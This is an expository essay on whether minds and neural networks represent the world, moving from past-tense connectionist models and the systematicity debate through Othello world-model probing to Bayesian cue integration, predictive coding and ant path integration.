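Their network received the sound of a verb and had to produce the sound of its past tense. They cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so that "came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Each group switched on 16 of the network's 460 input units. One unit, for instance, came on for any word with a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth, such as "came", "tap" or "dog". The 460 output units represented the past tense in the same way, with more than 200,000 weighted connections linking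 every input unit to every output unit.

In this network, a few dozen units together, rather than any single unit, stand for the word "came", and each of them also helps to stand for many other words. This is a distributed representation. Its vehicle is the whole pattern, so removing one unit makes the representations of many words slightly less accurate instead of deleting one word. Each unit on its own stands for a fragment of sound. The network's knowledge of verbs is also distributed. The same weights turn "give" into "gave" and "live" into "lived", and Rumelhart and McClelland warn that it isn't quite right to say that the network stores individual pairs.

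They showed the effect of this with a toy network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Every input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The correct output keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible patterns, 17 obey this rule, and the exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right about 90 per cent of the time. Next they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds the network wrongly swapped the exception's 7 for an 8, because the 17 regular examples in every round had pushed the shared weights towards swapping. After 500 rounds it was nearly always right on all the patterns, including the exception. Children go through the same sequence with irregular past tenses.

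For the full simulation they used 506 common verbs.

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | 10 rounds of training on their own |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | 190 further rounds, together with the first ten |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | testing only |

After the first ten rounds the network did well on "come", "go", "give" and the rest. When the 410 verbs arrived, it got worse at the irregular ones, and from about the 11th round to the 30th, answers like "goed" were stronger than the correct ones. For "give", Rumelhart and McClelland compared the strength of "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". They used short lists like this for most of the study because considering all strings of sounds would have taken over three years of computer time. The correct forms then slowly recovered. The network also matched children in some finer details.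 Children make errors like "goed" earlier than errors like "wented", and the network's "gaved" answers grew stronger relative to its "gived" answers as training went on. Preschoolers tend to leave verbs that end in t or d unchanged, and so did the network.

The network got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right on the 86 verbs it had not been trained on. For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept", and for "cling" both "clinged" and "clung". For "mail" it produced "membled" as well as the correct "mailed".

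### Pinker and Prince's reply

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince examined the model assumption by assumption. They thought it was a tour de force, but wrong in almost every respect.

They first criticized how the network turned words into units. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both break into the same set of three-sound groups, so the network could not tell them apart. The same coding made it as easy to learn to reverse every word as to leave it unchanged, though no language forms anything by reversing words. And since the network received only sounds, it could give two verbs that sound alike only one past tense. People can give them different ones. A hockey player who has hit someone with a raised stick has "high-sticked" them, and nobody says "high-stuck",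 because the verb comes from the noun "stick" and verbs made from nouns are regular.

Pinker and Prince also judged the network's performance on new verbs much more harshly than Rumelhart and McClelland had. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the network produced only the correct form. For another 12 it produced the correct form alongside a wrong one, for six it produced only wrong forms, and for six, including "jump" and "soak", it produced no strong answer at all. Rumelhart and McClelland emphasized the 60 verbs for which the correct form was among the strong answers, while Pinker and Prince emphasized the 24 on which the network failed in some way after about 200 rounds of training on more than 300 regular verbs. Adults can easily form the past tense of "soak", so the harsher count is fairer for a model of adult speech.

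The network began to make errors such as "goed" exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in its training from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. Pinker and Prince's most damaging point was that children's verbs show no such change. In records of children's speech, they found that regular verbs make up about half of a child's verbs before, during and after the onset of these errors. Plurals show the difficulty even more clearly. Nearly all English nouns have regular plurals, so no child meets a sudden influx of them, yet one boy, Adam, said "feet" nine times from the age of two before he said "foots" at nearly four.

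The failures of 1986 came from one network's design, and the objections to it don't all count equally against networks in general. The three-sound coding was a poor choice that later modellers dropped, and a network can be given information about where a verb comes from. By 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell had trained a more modern network, which reads and writes words sound by sound, to produce English past tenses almost without error, without changing the set of training verbs partway through.

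The children's errors are weak evidence for either side. Pinker and Prince sketched a small system of explicit rules that gain strength with each example and compete to supply the past tense, and it would also go through a period of producing "goed". Other evidence favours two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule for the rest. Children's command of irregular forms is best predicted by their age, and so by how long they have had to hear them, while their command of regular forms goes with the length of their sentences, a measure of their grammar. In other experiments, adults added "-ed" as readily to a verb that sounds like nothing in English ("ploamph") as to a normal-sounding one ("plip"), which is hard to explain if they are generalising from similar verbs. It remains possible that one network with richer inputs could do both jobs. Rumelhart and McClelland did establish that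 behaviour which fits a rule is not enough to show that the rule is explicitly represented in the head.

Fodor and his allies could accept that without giving up much, because a symbol machine need not store its rules either. The rules may be built into the machine, and only the strings of symbols it works on have to be explicit. The real dispute is therefore over whether thoughts are made of reusable parts.

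### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn took up that dispute in 1988 in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They objected to networks only as a theory of thinking, since they held that thought is systematic.

A network could have one unit for John-as-lover, one for the-girl-as-loved, and so on, and represent the thought that John loves the girl when all of these are on. But John-as-loved would be a separate unit, no more closely connected to John-as-lover than to a unit for having a handle. A mind built like this could think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John, like someone who has learnt a foreign language from a phrase book. Actual minds that can think one of these thoughts can also think the other.

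A connectionist could wire up a network so that its thoughts have reusable parts. Then, they said, the network merely implements a symbol system. The VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a collection of elements that pass on excitation and switch at a threshold, but nobody concludes that the programs running on it are made of spreading excitation. *Systematicity redux* combines the two halves of the argument into a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind's basic design. If it explains systematicity by building a language of thought out of units, it offers no alternative to that language.

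The weak spot is the word "merely". Pinker and Prince had already allowed for a middle case, a network whose states have meanings and parts, but whose parts and operations differ from those a symbol theorist would have proposed. There may be many such designs between a phrase book and a VAX, and connectionists spent several years looking for them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen such networks, by Jordan Pollack, Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others, and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge.

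Smolensky's proposal is the easiest to work through by hand. Each person and each role gets a short list of numbers: John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover is (1, 1) and the loved one is (1, −1). Putting John in the role of lover means multiplying each of his numbers by each of the role's, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Mary as the loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1. Adding the two lists place by place gives 4, −2, 3, 1, the activity of four units that represents "John loves Mary". The same steps give 4, 2, 3, −1 for "Mary loves John". No unit stands for John in either pattern, but another layer of units can recover who the lover is by computing two weighted sums, half the sum of the first two numbers and half the sum of the last two. The first pattern gives 1 and 2, which are John's numbers, and the second gives 3 and 1, which are Mary's.

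Any system that can represent one of these thoughts by this method can represent the other. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John is still missing from the pattern. In a written sentence the word "John" is physically there and can cause things to happen, whereas in Smolensky's pattern it exists only for someone who knows how to extract it. They added that a network does not have to use this scheme, so the scheme does not explain why minds must be systematic. But a symbol machine does not have to be systematic either. A programmer can easily write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both sides therefore need a further explanation of why minds are systematic.

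In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an experiment in *Nature* in which people learnt a few invented words from examples. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one and "dax fep" means three red ones, then "wif fep" should mean three green ones. People were right about four times in five on combinations they had not seen. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard neural network of the kind used for language on a hundred thousand similar puzzles. Each puzzle gave the words new meanings, so the network could do well only by learning to recombine them. It became about as accurate as the people and made some of the same mistakes, such as assuming that each word always stands for exactly one circle. It had no built-in symbols or grammar. It still failed on instructions that called for longer answers than any in its training.

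Language models have since gone well beyond such puzzles, and combine words, program code and mathematical notation in new ways. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how they combine things by giving them texts saying, in effect, that Alice lives in one capital and Bob in another. They found that a model adds the same tag, a pattern of activity, to a name and to its city. When they swapped the tags, the models swapped the cities in their answers. The tags look a good deal like the slots of a symbol system, and a defender of Fodor may fairly claim them as such. But no one designed the tags, which came out of training a network to predict text, and the network's representations overlap and come in degrees. I would call this arrangement Pinker and Prince's middle case, if anything is.

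### A network that has never seen the board

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board, one with black discs and one with white. When a player places a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's discs, the whole row changes to the player's colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so a list of the moves so far does not directly show who owns which square.

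*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and others, describes a network trained only on such lists. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary codes, one for every square that is empty at the start. The network had to predict the next move without being given a picture of the board, the rules, or the fact that there were two colours. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it was learning which moves are legal rather than which are good.

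On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy and about 5 per cent for a copy trained on championship games. Memory alone cannot account for this, because the researchers also chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves, left every game that began with it out of the training data, and found that the network's error rate on those games was 0.02 per cent.

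The network might still have learned only a large collection of surface habits about which codes tend to follow which. To see whether it was keeping track of the board, the researchers examined the 512 numbers that each layer holds for every move in the list. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to work out from these numbers what was on each square. The probe succeeded only when it was itself a small network, so it might have been working out the board instead of finding it already represented in the numbers. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They showed that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough if the probe is trained to tell whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white.

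This detail bears on what such a model represents. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) contrast the view that a world model should mirror reality with the view that it should be a map for action, marking only the differences that matter to the system's task. A spectator sees black and white discs, but whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and the network came to code the board in those terms.

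### Reading the board and changing it

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it, as the strictest of neuroscientists' three senses of representation requires. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the same objection to current claims about large models. They cite a mathematical result that makes the objection more urgent, which is that the bigger a network is, the more of its activity will match any given property of the world by accident.

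The remedy is to change the activity and see how the network's output changes. Researchers had earlier trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one unit whose activity tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at one value made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at another made it write hostile ones.

The Othello researchers did the same with single squares. They took a mid-game position and shifted the network's activity just enough to flip the color of one disc in the probe's output. Although the list of moves stayed the same, the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for arrangements of discs that no real game could produce, so the network can hardly have memorized the answers from training.

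The result also bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint about Smolensky's patterns. No single unit in the Othello network stands for a given square. Yet researchers can change one square's contribution to the pattern on its own, and the network's later moves then change as one would expect if the square itself had changed. Evidently, a part of a thought can have effects without being a separate object like a word on a page.

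### How complete is the model?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello games and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled boards to fit the match. The models developed similar features, which suggests that their representation of the board comes from the structure of the game rather than the design of any one model.

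Other studies of the original network found that it uses a variety of brittle rules of thumb as well as its inner board, so the board explains only part of its behaviour.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested how complete a network's inner model is by examining only its outputs. Two different series of moves in Othello can lead to the same position, and a system that tracks the position should then allow the same continuations after both. A network trained on random Othello games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games did badly, probably because experts never play most legal moves. The researchers also tested networks trained on taxi routes through New York. These gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed about one per cent of the streets, the directions became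 much less accurate. A network can therefore predict well with a flawed model, and the flaws can cause errors when circumstances change.

People who argue about whether a network "has a world model" often mean different things by the phrase. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a set of tests. They simplify the state of the world, here the Othello board, to what the model is supposed to capture, here the owner of each square. They then apply a simple function, such as a weighted sum, to the network's inner activity. If the two results match, the activity contains a model of the board. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the board itself, even if the network had not.

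Several further conditions exclude cheap successes:

- The model must be learned. If an equally simple function could read the board straight from the input, the network has added nothing.
- It must be emergent, meaning that nobody can read it just as simply from the output. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or hostile will obviously contain information about which they are.
- It must be causal. Changing it has to change some aspect of the output in the way the model predicts.

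The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Other researchers have found something like a map of the world in the activity of language models, with cities laid out by latitude and longitude. But simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map, so Li and colleagues think it would take more work to show that the networks learned their maps.

A causal model is complete if it determines the output by itself. A complete model is possible in principle for Othello, because the position and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. The rules of thumb show that the network only approximates such a model. For large general systems, Li and colleagues expect at most local models, which work only for some kinds of input.

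Their tests look inside the network and deliberately ignore how well it performs. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up each series of moves in a table, and it would be odd to say that such a program had a model of the game. Their definition is also weaker than Craik's. He wanted a small-scale model on which an organism could try out several actions before choosing one. Li and colleagues require only that the network represent the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. The Othello network meets this weaker standard to a good approximation. Its training never favoured a winning move over a losing one, so its success at predicting legal moves is no evidence that it looks ahead.

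## Judging size by sight and touch: perception as Bayesian inference

The Othello network predicts moves by keeping track of a board that isn't in its input. People are in a similar position when they look at something, because many different scenes could have caused the pattern of light that reaches the eye. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that we see whichever objects would normally have caused that pattern, and he called this unconscious inference. It resembles reasoning from an effect to its cause, but we don't notice ourselves doing it and can't stop. If you close your eyes and press gently on the outer corner of one eyelid, you see a glow on the side near your nose. Light that reaches the outer part of the retina normally comes from the nose side, so the glow appears there, and knowing that your finger caused it doesn't make it move.

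Helmholtz had no formula for these inferences. Researchers now use a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It gives the confidence someone should have in a hypothesis H after receiving evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, gives the posterior, P(H | E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

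Suppose you see a round patch on a wall that is brighter at the top. A bump looks like this when lit from above, and a dent looks like this when lit from below. Suppose also that light comes from above nine times in ten, and that dents are three times as common as bumps on such walls. Likelihood times prior is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for a bump and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for a dent. The overall probability of the evidence is the sum, 0.3, so the probability of a bump is 0.225 ÷ 0.3, or 75 per cent. People do tend to see such patches as bumps, even in a flat picture on a screen.

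Rescorla (2025) points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that this framework began as a theory of how people ought to reason. Psychologists turned it into a theory of how minds work, and they got some of their most exact results from studying perception.

### A ridge that is seen and felt

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested how people combine sight and touch. Observers judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm from its lower edge to its upper edge, by looking at it, by gripping it between finger and thumb, or by doing both. They looked into a mirror that reflected a screen, wearing glasses that gave each eye a slightly different image, so that a field of random dots appeared as a ridge standing 30 mm in front of a background. The mirror hid their right hand. Beneath it, two motorised arms pushed back against the finger and thumb wherever the ridge's edges were supposed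 to be. This let Ernst and Banks set the seen height and the felt height separately. They could also make sight less reliable by moving each dot a random distance nearer or further away. At the highest of four noise levels, the dots' depths varied over a range twice as large as the step between ridge and background.

They began by measuring how precisely people judge height with one sense. Observers saw or felt two ridges for a second each and chose the taller. With touch alone, a ridge had to be about 8.5 per cent taller than the other for observers to choose it 84 per cent of the time. With sight alone, it had to be about 4 per cent taller without noise and 20 per cent taller with the most noise.

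These measurements yield a prediction for both senses together. If each sense is right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve and are independent of the other's, the most precise estimate is a weighted average:

combined height = wₛ × seen height + wₜ × felt height

wₛ = (1/σₛ²) ÷ (1/σₛ² + 1/σₜ²)

Here σₛ and σₜ are the standard deviations of sight and touch, roughly the typical size of their errors, and wₜ is 1 − wₛ. Each sense's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation.

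Suppose sight gives 54 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and touch gives 58 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The variances are 4 and 16, and their inverses are 0.25 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.3125. Sight therefore gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.3125 = 0.8, and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 58 = 54.8 mm. Its variance is 1 ÷ 0.3125 = 3.2, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 mm, which is slightly better than sight alone even though touch is the less reliable sense.

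This is what Bayes' rule gives with a flat prior, which treats all heights as equally probable at the start. Someone who had learnt that ridges in this laboratory are usually about 50 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, could treat that expectation as a third measurement. It would have the same weight as touch, and the estimate would drop to 54.0 mm. Ernst and Banks assumed a flat prior, so their experiment tests how people combine two pieces of evidence and provides little information about how they use expectations.

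In the main experiment, observers compared an ordinary ridge with one whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. None of the four observers noticed the conflict. If a ridge that is 58 mm to the eye and 52 mm to the hand seems as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm, sight has a weight of 0.8, because 56.8 is four-fifths of the way from the felt height to the seen one. Measurements of each sense alone implied that this weight should fall from about 0.8 without visual noise to about 0.15 with the most noise, and the observed weights were close to these predictions. The noise changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have adjusted their weighting within the one second that each ridge was present.

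Matching weights would not be enough to show that people average the two senses. Someone who relied on sight in four trials out of five and on touch in the fifth would give the same judgements on average, but those judgements would vary more than if they used sight alone. Averaging should make judgements more precise than either sense allows. Observers using both senses were more precise, by about the predicted amount. Ernst and Banks took every figure in the prediction from tests of single senses, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. This makes the match much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

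The weighting rule also works beyond this apparatus, within limits. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had people judge the size of a disc held edge-on between finger and thumb. The cues included the distance between the fingers and the dent that the disc's curve makes in the skin. Optimal weighting described people's judgements better than reliance on the better cue alone or a plain average. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that people combine sight and touch almost optimally when the seen and felt objects are in the same place, and less so when they are apart. This makes sense because objects in different places are probably different objects. Monica Gori and colleagues (2008) found that children under about eight don't combine the senses in this way, and rely on touch to judge size even when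 their sight is more precise.

### Calculating, or only behaving as if

The brain might produce these judgements by calculating with states that stand for how reliable each sense is. Or it might merely behave as if it were calculating, as a soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest surface without calculating any areas.

*Bayesian Cue Integration as a Developmental Outcome of Reward Mediated Learning* gives an example of the second possibility. It describes a model that learned, from reward alone, to turn towards a source of noisy sights and sounds. After 100,000 training steps, its errors were distributed much as the optimal Bayesian model predicts, although nobody had given it Bayes' rule. Behaviour that fits the rule is therefore no better evidence that the mind uses it than it was with children's past tenses.

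Jones and Love (2011) object to research that explains behaviour entirely by what would be rational and ignores the processes behind it. They compare it to behaviourism, which tried to do psychology without inner states. Bayesian modellers can answer that they work at Marr's top level, describing what a system computes and why. This is a fair defence, but it means their models don't support the claim that thinking is literally computation.

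Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a different complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers can choose priors and likelihoods after seeing the data, which lets them make nearly any behaviour look optimal, and that they seldom check whether a simpler model fits just as well. In the size–weight illusion, for example, people lift a large box and a small box of equal weight, and the small one feels heavier. If people averaged the sensation with their expectation that large things weigh more, the large one should feel heavier. Researchers described the illusion as anti-Bayesian until 2016, when Megan Peters and colleagues published a Bayesian model, based on expectations about density, that produces it. Their model may be right, but if Bayesian theory can explain both the illusion and its opposite, neither result is much evidence for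 the theory.

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found suboptimal judgements throughout perception. For example, when one of two faint stimuli appears more often than the other, people shift their guesses towards it, but by less than they should. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead spell out each observer's likelihoods, priors, loss function and decision rule. Their review is evidence against the idea that Bayes' rule governs all perception, but it is less of a problem for the view that the brain calculates with probabilities and sometimes does it badly.

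Rescorla grants that some Bayesian models are better than others, but argues that many are well confirmed and that we have good reason to think they are approximately true descriptions of mental activity, much of it unconscious. He thinks that treating them only as tools for prediction leaves too much unexplained.

His best support comes from experiments that change one part of the supposed calculation. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Ernst let people feel shaded shapes while looking at them, and made the shapes feel as they would if the light came from an unexpected direction. With practice, people's assumption about where light comes from shifted, and the shift also appeared in a task they had not practised. We would expect this if several processes drew on a single state that carried the assumption, but not if people had a separate habit for each task.

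In *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) reply that the Bayesian approach is no simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, so its general virtues do not justify believing in it. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts the whole programme for its elegance, but the transfer of a prior between tasks has to be explained case by case. Williams and Drayson usefully point out that a scientist can take a model literally or treat it as a convenient fiction, whether it describes inputs and outputs or neural mechanisms. People often assume that the first kind must be an "as if" model and the second must be meant literally.

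### How neurons could carry uncertainty

If the brain does calculate with probabilities, neurons must represent them somehow. In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget worked out a simple way they could do this. For example, each neuron in a group might fire most at its own preferred height, with its response falling off on either side in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mm. Neurons fire irregularly, and under standard assumptions about this irregularity the best estimate of the height is the average of the preferred heights, counting each neuron once for every spike (electrical pulse) it fires. The variance of that estimate is 64 mm² (the square of 8 mm) divided by the number of spikes, so more spikes mean less uncertainty.

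In the earlier example, sight might produce 16 spikes averaging 54 mm, which gives a variance of 64 ÷ 16 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2 mm. Touch might produce four spikes averaging 58 mm, with a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 mm. If a third group of neurons adds the spikes from matching neurons in the other two, it receives 20 spikes, with an average of (16 × 54 + 4 × 58) ÷ 20 = 54.8 mm and a variance of 64 ÷ 20 = 3.2. These are exactly the values that Bayes' rule gave, obtained without any neuron calculating a weight.

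The example undermines the contrast between calculating and behaving as if one were calculating. Each pattern of activity represents both a height and its uncertainty, and adding the patterns gives the right answer for both, though nothing in the circuit looks like a formula. Other researchers think that the activity at each moment corresponds to one possible height, and that how much it varies from moment to moment represents the uncertainty. Both proposals make the same predictions about Ernst and Banks's ridges, so only recordings from neurons can decide between them.

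By Baker and colleagues' strictest standard, such a pattern represents uncertainty only if the animal uses it. Edgar Walker and colleagues came close to showing such use in 2020. They trained monkeys to sort tilted images into two categories with the same average tilt, one clustered tightly around it and the other widely spread. The best dividing line between the categories depends on how sure the monkey is of the tilt. The researchers decoded the uncertainty on each trial from activity in the visual cortex, and found that its fluctuations helped to predict the monkey's choices even when the image was the same. They did not intervene on the neurons, so this is only a correlation, but it links the decoded uncertainty to the animal's behavior and not just to the stimulus.

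### Perception by correcting predictions

Predictive coding is another account of how a brain could arrive at Bayesian estimates. In the classic version, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex, higher areas send down predictions of the activity in lower areas. Lower areas send back only the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The higher areas then adjust their estimates to make the errors as small as possible.

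Suppose the network's current estimate for the ridge is 50 mm. The errors are +4 mm for sight and +8 mm for touch. Dividing each error by the variance of that sense gives 1 and 0.5, so the estimate should rise. It stops rising at 54.8 mm, where the errors are −0.8 mm and +3.2 mm. Divided by their variances, these become −0.2 and +0.2, which cancel. The network reaches the same weighted average by small corrections.

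Rao and Ballard used their model to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but much less when the line extends beyond the region they cover. In the model, the rest of a long line makes its middle predictable, so the cells that carry the prediction error respond less. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) notes that "predictive coding" first referred to efficient coding, a way to avoid sending redundant signals, and later to Bayesian inference in a hierarchy.

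Philosophers such as Andy Clark and Jakob Hohwy have extended the idea into predictive processing, a theory of the mind as a whole. On this theory, the brain mainly works to reduce prediction error. Attending to something means giving its errors more weight, and acting means moving so that a prediction comes true. Unlike Ernst and Banks's formula, the theory covers perception, attention and action with one process, but it is vaguer. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) argue in *Testable or bust* that modellers can adjust the framework to fit any phenomenon, including impossible ones, so it is a set of modelling tools and not yet a theory.

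Some specific versions of the theory have failed tests. *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* (2026) reviews recordings made during perception and shifts of attention, and finds that signalling between cortical areas differs from what predictive coding implies. In another case, neuroscientists had long interpreted the gradual rise in some neurons' activity before a stimulus as anticipation. Farzaneh Najafi's laboratory compared mice given sights and sounds at regular intervals with mice given them unpredictably. According to Georgia Tech's *A Neuroscientist Went Looking for Prediction. She Found Time Instead* (2026), the rise was much the same in both conditions and appeared in the first few trials, before the animals could have learnt any pattern. Najafi concluded that the neurons track the time since the last stimulus.

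Research on language has seen a similar reversal. Brain activity just before a word can be linked to that word even if the brain doesn't predict it, because neighbouring words are related and a response to the words already heard will correlate with the next one. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026) explains that Inés Schönmann and colleagues reanalysed data that had looked like direct evidence of prediction, and showed that the structure of language could account for the link.

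### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more general principle that he thinks applies to anything that stays alive. An organism can survive in only a small range of conditions. A fish has to stay in water, and a person's body temperature has to stay near 37°C. An organism that survives will therefore mostly receive sensory inputs typical of those conditions, and rarely ones that are improbable for its kind. The surprise of an input E, −ln P(E), measures how improbable it is.

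Working out surprise directly means adding up the probability of the input under every possible cause, which is impractical when there are countless causes. Friston replaces it with a quantity that is never smaller than surprise:

free energy = (distance between the current guess and the Bayesian posterior) − ln P(E)

In the example of the patch on the wall, the probability of the evidence was 0.3, so its surprise is 1.20. For a guess that gives bump and dent equal chances, the distance from the correct 75 and 25 per cent is 0.14, and the free energy is 1.35. Correcting the guess lowers free energy to 1.20, the minimum for that evidence. Reducing it further requires changing the evidence by acting, as when a person who feels unexpectedly cold puts on a coat. The principle treats perception and action as two ways to reduce free energy, and under suitable assumptions predictive coding is a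 way of carrying out the principle.

None of this settles whether organisms need representations. In Rao and Ballard's model, the estimate in the higher area does stand for features of the scene, since it can be wrong about them and the rest of the network uses it. Friston's principle requires much less of a system. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam will synchronize, and someone could describe each clock as inferring the other's motion, but few would conclude that clocks have representations. Friston himself often writes that systems behave as if they were making inferences.

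*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* goes further, arguing that the principle is incompatible with Helmholtz's view of perception and should be separated from it. A scientist gives up a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, whereas an organism has to act so that the hypothesis that it is alive and well stays true. If the brain were a scientist, it would therefore be one who rigs the experiments. This is a good objection to the analogy with science but a weaker one to representations, because a person putting on a coat may still need to know where the coat is.

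### Prediction and anticipation

In *A brief critique of predictive coding* (2017), Brette points out that the higher areas in Rao and Ballard's model estimate what the lower areas are receiving now, not what will happen next. The lower areas send only what the estimate missed. This is compression, like storing only the changes between frames in a video file. Brette repeats the objection in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* (2026).

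The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow replied that a prediction only requires missing data, which need not be about the future. You can predict whether a coin under your hand shows heads, although it has already landed. Pitkow is right about the word, but Brette's main point still holds, because a theory of such predictions doesn't explain how animals prepare for what is coming. Brains do seem to look ahead. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) cites studies in which the human brain represented the next position of a moving object before input from that position arrived. These studies support the idea that brains predict the future, but they don't show that a circuit like Rao and Ballard's is responsible.

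Brette also objects that even a model of the future is no use to an animal that can do nothing about what will happen. The animal needs to know what might happen depending on what it does. In 2017 he described this as manipulating models of the world, which is close to what Craik proposed in 1943. Friston's more recent models partly answer this objection, since they compare possible courses of action by the outcomes each would lead to.

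By 2026 Brette was making a different distinction. On the podcast episode Brain Inspired's *BI 235 Romain Brette*, he explained that to predict is to say something in advance, while to anticipate is to do something in advance. Posture is one of his examples. A passenger who stands on a bus and leans forward before it pulls away has anticipated the jolt, and the lean keeps them steady without describing anything. A fielder may likewise get to a ball without predicting where it will land. What causes the passenger to lean probably depends on the case. Habit could be enough for someone who takes the same bus every morning and feels the engine change. It would not be enough for a passenger who leans because a friend has just warned them that this driver brakes hard.

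## How ants and flies keep their direction

A desert ant searching for food may wander more than 100 metres across a Saharan salt pan with no landmarks. Once it finds food, it runs almost straight back to the nest. Habit can't explain this, because the route home is new each time. The ant must have kept track of where the nest was all the way out.

Biologists call this ability path integration, and sailors call it dead reckoning. Suppose an ant walks 3 m north and then 4 m east. The nest is now 3 m to the south and 4 m to the west. By Pythagoras's theorem it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m away, in a direction 53 degrees west of due south, which is roughly south-west. The ant need not remember the two legs separately. Two running totals are enough if it updates both at every step:

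north total + step length × cos(heading)

east total + step length × sin(heading)

Here the heading is the angle clockwise from north. With their signs reversed, the totals always give the way home.

Ants behave as if they kept such running totals. *Desert ant navigation* (Wehner, 2003) describes ants that walked straight out to a feeder past barriers they could cross in only one direction. On the way back the barriers forced them into detours, and after each detour they headed for the nest along a new line. They get their direction from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky (light whose waves vibrate mainly in one plane). Researchers found it harder to work out how ants measure distance. Ants judge it well whatever load they carry, so they don't measure it by effort, and they can judge it in complete darkness.

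### Stilts and stumps

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether ants keep something like a count of their steps. They trained ants to walk 10 m from the nest to a feeder along a straight, featureless channel. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts, and shortened others' by cutting through the shin. They then gave each ant food to carry home and released it in a longer channel parallel to the first. When an ant reaches the place where it expects the nest and doesn't find it, it runs back and forth. The middle of this search shows how far away the ant took home to be.

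| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | (not altered) |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants on stilts walked one and a half times as far as they should have, and ants on stumps ended their run little more than halfway. High-speed film of other ants confirmed that those on stilts took longer strides. This needed checking because people on stilts take shorter ones.

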